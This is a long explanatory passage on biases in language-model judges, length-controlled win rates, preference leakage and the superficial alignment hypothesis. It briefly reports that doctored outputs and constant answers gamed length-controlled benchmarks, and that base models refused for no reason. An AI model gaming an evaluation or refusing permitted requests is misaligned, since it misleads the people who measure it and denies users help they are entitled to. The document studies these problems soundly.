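A judge's overall verdict depends on how it weights different qualities, even if its prompt doesn't specify the weights. To measure them, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that the judge gave separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict. The prompt also included an instruction not to favor longer responses. The judges were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

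Across the contestants, overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with style scores, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. The pattern was similar for all four judges.

Correctness also tracks the verdict closely, so these correlations don't prove that style determines it. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the marks for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. This may be because good answers deserve high marks on all three, or because a polished style raises the mark for correctness.

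Altering the answers gives more direct evidence. Feuer and colleagues took the answers from their highest-scoring model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in three ways without changing the facts. They made a fourth version themselves by changing one important fact in each answer. GPT-4o-mini then judged all four versions.

| Change to every answer | Share of the original score lost |
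|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Rude and sarcastic | 96% |

A score of 40 would fall to about 35 with the wrong facts, 15 with the concise answers and less than 2 with the sarcastic ones.

The changes differ greatly in size, so the results don't mean that judges give tone seven times as much weight as truth. In the paper's example, the original answer is a long plan for building a chatbot. The wrong version changes one sentence to recommend formatting the data inconsistently, while the sarcastic version has jibes throughout. GPT-4o-mini wrote the concise versions under instructions to delete helpful tips and comments in code, so those answers probably lost useful content as well as padding. Human readers didn't rate the altered answers, and many would presumably also dislike an assistant that was trying to annoy them.

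GPT-4o-mini may also have failed to detect the errors, rather than detecting them and penalizing them lightly. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that one small judge, on one benchmark, deducted much less for a single planted error than for brevity or rudeness. This is still a problem for research on data selection, because a model trained on Alpaca's short answers could lose badly on such a benchmark even if its answers were accurate.

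An impressive-looking feature can lower a model's score. When Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers, its score fell by nearly half, and GPT-4o-mini often called the references unnecessary.

They also compared rankings of eight leading models. The rankings from HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard's correlation was only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, but 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, the public site where people compare chatbots. Arena-Hard's agreement with the two test collections looks weak, but eight models are too few to estimate it precisely. With so few models, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.9.

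### SOS-Bench and the effect of more data

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to measure progress without a preference judge. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, with about 152,000 test items, into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They treat these scores as rough measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, respectively. The link between knowledge and honesty is the weakest, since a model can score well on knowledge tests and still mislead people.

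They then scored Llama-3-8B models trained on different public datasets. The model in the last row also received preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then preferences | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

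A developer relying on Arena-Hard would choose Magpie over the Tülu 2 mixture and get a model that does worse on all three ground-truth scores. Preference training then more than doubled the Arena-Hard score, while world knowledge fell.

Across the fine-tuning datasets, size predicted all three SOS-Bench scores better than curation method did. The effect was largest for instruction following, and Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't fit the pattern. A repeat of the experiment with Mistral-7B showed the same trends but weaker correlations. Feuer and colleagues present this as evidence against LIMA's claim that a small, carefully chosen set is enough.

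The comparison doesn't isolate size, however, because the datasets also differ in source, subject and style, and larger ones generally allowed more training, up to 10,000 steps. Drawing random subsets of different sizes from one pool is a cleaner test. When Xia and colleagues did this, 10,000 examples gave most of the improvement that a million did, so more data helps, but each additional example helps much less.

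Variety seems to matter too. A model trained on Replete Coder, a programming dataset of 2.8 million examples, scored 5.3 on coding, while one trained on Bagel, a general mixture of 4 million, scored 18.6. In mathematics, a model trained on MetaMath's 400,000 examples scored 3.3, compared with 10.7 for Bagel. But Numina-CoT, another specialist set, scored 13.0 with 860,000 examples. Feuer and colleagues conclude that general training beats specialist training even in the specialist's field. For mathematics, that conclusion depends on Meta's assistant, which scored 13.8, and its lead over Numina-CoT is well within the margin of error.

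### Win rates at equal length

A more modest response to bias is to keep the judge and correct its scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) first showed how easily length could change a win rate. GPT-4-Turbo's standard answers score 50% against themselves by definition. Asking the model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against those answers to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

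Their correction fits a regression to the judge's existing verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability of a win is

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ measures how much better the model is overall. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so the 500th extra word matters less than the 50th. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction and $\psi$ is each model's sensitivity to it.

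Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all 805 instructions. Suppose $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is −1, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Ignoring difficulty, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.39)$, or 40%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%.

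The win rate at equal length is therefore a prediction about answers that the model never wrote. The method can also overcorrect. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary step, the regression may attribute part of that answer's advantage to length and remove it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people want to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

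The correction greatly reduced the effect on scores of asking for longer or shorter answers. GPT-4-Turbo now scored 41.9% when asked for concise answers and 51.6% when asked for detailed ones. Over 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real increase is only moderate (p = 0.07). In the rankings, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, while several open models trained on preferences fell 8.

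Benchmarks that control for length can still be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues doctored a set of GPT-4 outputs to exploit the correction, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced the score to 12.2%. Constant answers that ignore the question have also scored highly on benchmarks of this kind.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits and found that even its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as the limits varied. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a very short answer can leave out something important. But a six-point range for one model is larger than many of the differences between selection rules, so length control doesn't make small gaps trustworthy.

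The same paper argues that many requests have no correct length, since a question about a tennis player could call for two sentences or several pages. It therefore adds a word limit to each instruction, and any answer over the limit automatically loses. GPT-4-Turbo exceeded the limit nearly half the time. This tests whether a model can control its length, whereas the regression estimates what would happen if length didn't matter.

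### Judges in 2026

The main reason for length control was that GPT-4 tends to prefer the longer of two comparable answers, a finding that *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes. Other judges don't necessarily share that bias.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was meant to add no new facts. It also tested pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other, so a neutral judge would score zero.

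| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude preferred the shorter answers by a net six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence of a reversal. The gap between Claude and Llama is much harder to attribute to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer versions, so the two Gemini judges may have partly favored text from their own model family. When a longer answer was really more complete, all five judges chose it over a cut-off version in at least 88% of cases.

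The preference for markdown is stronger than the preference for length in every judge except Llama. It also seems stronger than readers' own preference. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Correcting only for length would leave this bias in place. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features, such as the presence of lists, to their regression.

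Other research appears to contradict the length results. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. It was 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B, which both showed a strong preference for length in Soumik's test.

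Soumik tries to hold content constant, while Norman and colleagues use natural pairs, in which the longer answer may be better or worse. More complete answers tend to be longer, so even an unbiased judge would probably show some positive correlation on natural pairs. Values this close to zero may therefore reflect how bias was measured as much as how the judges behave. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one prompt and don't claim that verbosity bias has disappeared.

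The newest judges seem to penalize padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took 500 pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and padded either the clearer or the less clear answer. They also had the judges compare the original pairs twice, because a judge sometimes changes its verdict even when the answers are the same. If padding changes 10% of verdicts and repetition changes 2%, the effect of padding is 8 percentage points. They call the effect a bias when it is reliably above 5 points.

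By that standard, padding the better answer biased all five current judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They tended to turn against the padded answer, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to favor it. They may sometimes have been right, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote the padding and could have made a clear answer less clear. Still, the result shows that a current judge may not share a 2023 judge's preference for length. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges, so a 2026 judge might rank their models differently.

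Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still affected the 2026 judges about as strongly as the older ones. The order of the answers now matters much less. It changed at most 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for the two judges from 2024.

Cheaper judges can bring back old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. At the median, 2026 language-model judges cost 37 times as much. But all eight typed models were sensitive to the order of the answers, and five were swayed by a claim that most people preferred one answer.

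Newer judges are much better at recognizing correct answers but only slightly better at predicting which answers people prefer. Norman and colleagues measured judges' agreement with each benchmark's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa was 0.33 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini took off only 13% for planted errors, so a stronger judge might well take off more. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, all 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51.

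### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor a model because of which model wrote its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage* by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained models, called students, against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

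Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on text from model $i$. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$, and $A_j$ is the average of $W_{jj}$ and $W_{ji}$. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini favors its own student equally, the score is 20%. Both judges read the same answers, so a real difference in quality can't produce a positive score unless the judges disagree about it.

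| Writers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% would mean that a student wins about 62% of comparisons under the judge that wrote its data and 38% under the other judge. That gap is large enough to reverse many of the rankings in research on data selection. But the effect almost disappears between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3. Perhaps those two models write similarly or favor similar answers, but Li, Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

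The size of the effect depends on how closely the writer and judge are related. For Mistral models trained on text from GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect averaged 23.6% when the writer was also the judge. It was 19.3% to 22.3% when the writer was a model that had learned from the judge's text. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the writer's series, such as GPT-4-Turbo for GPT-4o's text. With a judge from an older series, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 2.8%.

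Supervised fine-tuning on the models' own answers produced the most preference leakage. Training on the models' preferences between answers gave a leakage score of 5.2%, and putting a few of their answers in the prompt produced no leakage. When Li, Sun and colleagues mixed model-written data with other data, leakage rose with the share of model-written data, and they found no clear safe threshold.

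The judges don't seem to recognize their students' answers, since they did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers clearly had distinctive patterns. Rewriting the answers to remove these patterns lowered the GPT-Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewrite changed style, 9.8% when it changed format and 11.2% when it changed wording. The judges may therefore be responding to familiar presentation without identifying its source.

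Leakage could affect any comparison between model-written and human-written training data. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the long Alpaca answers that beat LIMA, and GPT-4 was one of the judges. The measured effect was small when the two models came from different series, as these do, so leakage probably doesn't explain the wide margin over LIMA. But Li, Sun and colleagues compared students that were both trained on model-written text, and the bias could be larger when only one of them is.

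### Which results hold without a language-model judge

The evidence for simple selection rules varies in how much it depends on judges.

| Finding | Language-model judges | People | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest Alpaca answers beat the full set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Longest Alpaca answers beat LIMA | With two of three base models | Not tested | No |
| Rewritten long answers beat LIMA | Yes | Not tested | Roughly equal |
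| High-IFD examples beat random ones | Often | Yes, on Alpaca | Usually not, on larger pools |
| More predictable answers train better models | Yes | Not tested | Yes, mainly in mathematics and code |
| Longest reasoning traces beat random ones | Not used | Not tested | Usually in mathematics, not in code |

The claim that choosing data by length beats careful curation has the weakest support, because it rests only on judges' scores and LIMA does better on questions with known answers. The case for training on predictable answers is much stronger because it includes GSM8K scores, which a judge's preference for style or familiar text can't affect.

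Human raters preferred models trained on data selected by length or by IFD mainly when the alternative was a model trained on Alpaca's short answers. When the data came from WizardLM, raters only narrowly preferred the model trained on high-IFD examples.

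## What fine-tuning on a small dataset teaches a model

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets its knowledge and abilities almost entirely from pretraining. They write that alignment only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model can continue a question in many ways, including as a helpful assistant would, and on this view fine-tuning mainly makes it respond that way. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a fairly small set of examples should therefore be enough. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the hypothesis as a dominant perspective.

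The success of simple selection rules seems to support the idea that fine-tuning on a small dataset mainly teaches a model style. If the 1,000 longest answers, right or wrong, train as good an assistant as 1,000 hand-picked ones, the model is presumably learning something that long answers share, such as layout, tone and a habit of giving detail. This assumes that the test would have detected a difference in knowledge or reasoning. A judge that scores mainly form would rate the two assistants equally even if one were far less accurate.

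### When judges and answer keys disagree

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) show how large that difference can be in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 examples of the task being tested, either GSM8K or SubQA. SubQA questions take two steps, such as working out which actress played a role and then which government post she held. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study.

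| Test | LIMA model, accuracy | Task model, accuracy | LIMA model, win rate | Task model, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the LIMA model must have won with a wrong answer on at least 70% of the questions. The task model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of questions, but the LIMA model failed to win only 15.6%, so GPT-4o must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one at least 16% of the time. Presentation probably explains this, because GSM8K's training solutions are bare sequences of sub-questions and sums. GPT-4o doesn't always ignore content, since it favored the more accurate model on SubQA.

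People can make the same mistake. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on public ChatGPT conversations and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. The workers rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia on which ChatGPT scored 31, the training lowered LLaMA-7B's score from 17 to 10 and LLaMA-13B's from 20 to 15.

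The imitation models copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model's answer about a machine-learning algorithm had an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT's did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

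Some of the drop on Natural Questions may be due to format, since the test requires an exact match and a correct but chatty answer can fail. Format may also explain part of the 7B model's rise to 22 after training on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers. But the broad imitation data didn't improve MMLU or HumanEval scores either. Adding more of it didn't raise the human ratings, though using a larger base model did.

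These experiments undermine the argument based on simple rules, but they don't refute the hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues agree that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities. Their imitation models failed because copying a stronger model's style couldn't give them its knowledge.

### How little separates a base model from an assistant

Comparing models before and after alignment gives better evidence for the hypothesis. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), an aligned model answers a question, choosing its most probable token each time. At every position, the researchers give the base model the same question and the answer so far, and check how highly it ranks the aligned model's next token.

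When the chat version of Llama-2-7B answered 1,000 questions, 77.7% of its tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. Across three pairs of base and tuned 7-billion-parameter models, about 5% to 8% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model would have chosen the same tokens for the breed's name and most of the facts about its size.

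This measure makes the base model look more similar to the aligned model than it is, because the base model predicts each token from the aligned model's preceding text. Spelling and grammar also determine many tokens, so even two models of very different ability would probably agree on most tokens. At 77.7% agreement, the base model would choose a different token in about 45 places in a 200-token answer, and one of those can determine whether a calculation is correct. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

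Recent work on reinforcement learning supports that objection. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that training with checkable rewards improves reasoning while substantially shifting only a small fraction of a model's token predictions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that, on mathematics and reasoning tests, a reinforcement-learning method changed fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning, which shifted many formatting words. A small number of changed tokens therefore doesn't mean that training taught only style.

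Lin and colleagues also turned base models into assistants without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of the assistant's role and three example answers before the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all. The examples follow ChatGPT's habits: they restate the question, list points in detail and end with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including clarity and factual accuracy. The averages were:

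| Base model | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a plain template instead of the examples. A prompt of a thousand tokens therefore closed most of the gap, although the judges may share ChatGPT's biases. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

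The result also weakened when *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), from the same team as *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested URIAL on more base models. On MT-Bench's first turn, the prompted models came close to the official tuned versions but matched them only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn they did significantly worse, perhaps because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions.

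### Learning to follow instructions without seeing any

Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions from LIMA and fine-tuned models on the responses alone. This can teach a model what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. They used length-controlled AlpacaEval to compare each model with one fine-tuned normally on LIMA, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons after fine-tuning on responses alone, and 2.4% without fine-tuning. OLMo-7B, whose developers didn't intentionally include instruction data in pretraining, won 43.7% and 4.7%.

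The base models could evidently already match requests with answers. Given an Alpaca instruction, base Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to its real response than to a random other response 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. An untuned model still doesn't answer properly, because it assigns a higher probability to other text, such as a further question, than to either response.

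Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of response can still teach a model to follow other instructions to some extent. Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons after training only on GSM8K problems, 22.9% after training only on poems and 14.6% after training only on recipes. When asked how US states got their names, the poetry model answered in ordinary prose. But a model trained only on chess games won just 2.1% and replied to nearly everything with more chess.

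Hewitt and colleagues finally wrote an adapter by hand, with no training at all. It multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token $w$ by a second probability that comes from simple rules:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules raise the probability of stopping as the answer gets longer, penalize tokens that have already appeared, and adjust the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should", which the base model tended to use when refusing for no reason. With these rules, Llama-2-7B had a 24.4% win rate against the instruction-tuned model. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

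If almost any set of decent responses, or a few lines of code, can produce basic instruction following, we shouldn't expect different ways of choosing 1,000 examples to differ much on that ability. But 24% is still far from parity. The paper prints three answers from the rule-based model and describes only one as really good.

### What keeps improving with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the corollary by training Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on as many as 10,000 examples per task. The tasks were mathematics, coding, two-step questions and following precise instructions. Scores roughly followed a power law,

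$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 4, for instance, sixteen times as much data would double the score. A percentage can't grow this way forever, but most scores were still rising when the data ran out.

They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had largely leveled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full GSM8K training set of about 7,500. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on more data can improve a model beyond what a small set achieves. It's weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because the extra examples may have taught Llama to reason or only to use more reliably what it already knew.

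In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote a direct and a two-step question about each. One two-step question required identifying the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus) and then naming her father. Training on the events and direct questions raised the base model's score on the two-step questions from 12 to 37. For a model already trained on two-step reasoning about older facts, the same training raised the score from 27 to 55.

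The paper concludes that practice in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. However, the two models gained 25 and 28 points, so most of the practiced model's lead existed before it saw the new facts. The evidence that practice helps is stronger when the event appears in the prompt, where the base model scored 34 and the practiced model 71. Fine-tuning did add facts to both models, but a hundred facts hardly contradict the claim that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

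Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objects to the hypothesis on different grounds in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025). He accepts that later training mostly extracts and amplifies behavior latent in the base model. His team raised the average score of its OLMoE model from 35 to 48 without changing most of the pretraining. But he denies that such changes are superficial, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on many other tests. He thinks that LIMA's few examples improved a narrow set of chat evaluations, and that readers drew the wrong lesson about how much data matters. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, similarly criticizes LIMA for reporting no benchmark tests.

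Lambert and Zhou largely agree about where a model's abilities come from. They disagree about whether "format" fairly describes what later training changes, and about whether a small dataset is enough.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace words such as "knowledge" and "format" with a quantity. Let $T$ be a task, such as solving school mathematics problems, and $\delta$ a target score, such as 90%. The complexity of the task at that score is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches it:

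$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that had to solve such problems from scratch would presumably be enormous, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, $\theta$, for free:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

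Under the hypothesis, many complex tasks each need only a short program, provided it can use a pretrained model. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short ones that work. The length of each is an upper limit on the task's conditional complexity. They count the program's code and everything stored in it, but not standard software libraries or the work that went into finding the program.

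They build programs in three ways, which correspond to earlier arguments for the hypothesis:

- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt, such as a few worked examples or a URIAL prompt, and places it before each question.
- **Data.** It stores compressed training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers.
- **Parameters.** It stores a small set of added weights, as in LoRA, and attaches them to the model.

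The model itself compresses the prompts and data. A token it gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. This bit count is the training loss in different units, and it is smaller for predictable text. At a perplexity of 4, or two bits per token, LIMA's roughly 750,000 tokens would fit into about 190 kilobytes.

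The tests covered GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, with pretrained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 545-byte program raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. For translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, data at medium lengths and added parameters at the longest.

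Getting the last few points can take a far longer program. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and 3 megabytes for its best IFEval score. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed 6.2 gigabytes for GSM8K. After the developers' own post-training, extending the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference to scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores reachable, and that after post-training a model needs very little extra information to reach them.

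The gigabyte figure is probably a very loose upper limit. It's about the size of all SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program apparently stored a fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that stored the training data and repeated the fine-tuning should reach a similar score in a few megabytes, since the largest dataset in the study takes up less than 4 MB. The post-training result also has a problem, because the developers had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval.

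Post-training shortened the programs and also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. None of the programs for the pretrained model came close to 82.8%, so either a much better program exists for that model or post-training added a good deal of information.

In these terms, Zhou and Raghavendra were looking at different parts of one curve. A small dataset improves a model a lot, and further improvement takes more and more data. Whether the initial improvement counts as "superficial" depends on the target score, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose. They also reject a narrower definition from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counts only what a model can gain from retraining its output layer. GSM8K does not meet that definition, but the method produces programs that are neither short nor accurate.

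The number of bits a model learns doesn't measure their effect on its behavior. A 545-byte program contains very little information, yet it can more than double a model's accuracy in mathematics. A dataset small enough to look harmless could likewise make a model much less truthful or safe.

### Four meanings of alignment

The word "alignment" can refer to any of four things, and a model can improve in one of them while getting worse in another.

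| Meaning | What selection studies usually measured |
|---|---|
| Format: the answer looks like an assistant's | Seldom separately, but it strongly affects judges' scores |
| Instruction following: the answer does what the user asked | Win rates and MT-Bench, sometimes IFEval |
| Factual accuracy: the answer is true | Multiple-choice tests, seldom the truth of open-ended answers |
| Safe conduct: the model refuses harmful requests and doesn't deceive | Almost never |

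Gudibande's imitation models improved in format, but their factual score fell. Their text became less toxic because they had also learned ChatGPT's tendency to decline requests.

In the LIMA study's small safety test, the 65-billion-parameter model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The 13 safety examples in its training data had taught it to refuse obvious cases, but it was more likely to comply when the malicious intent was implicit. This is roughly what one would expect if it had learned how to word a refusal better than why to refuse.

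### Whether training on style changes truthfulness and safety

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five existing assistant models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on 1,617 conversations between people and chatbots. The chatbot's replies had been rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. Error rates on four tests of facts, medical knowledge and resistance to falsehoods rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points.

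This change barely showed up in the usual checks. MMLU scores fell for only one of the five models, GSM8K scores held up, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. A selection study that reported only those measures would have missed the change.

To test whether warmth was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise tone. Errors ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than in the original models. This suggests that warmth was the cause, but they didn't train a control on the unaltered replies.

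Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that control. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

| Model and test | Before | Original replies | Warm replies |
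|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary ChatGPT conversations lowered test scores about as much as fine-tuning on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between chat data and the tests. This matters for data selection because IFD favors this kind of conversation.

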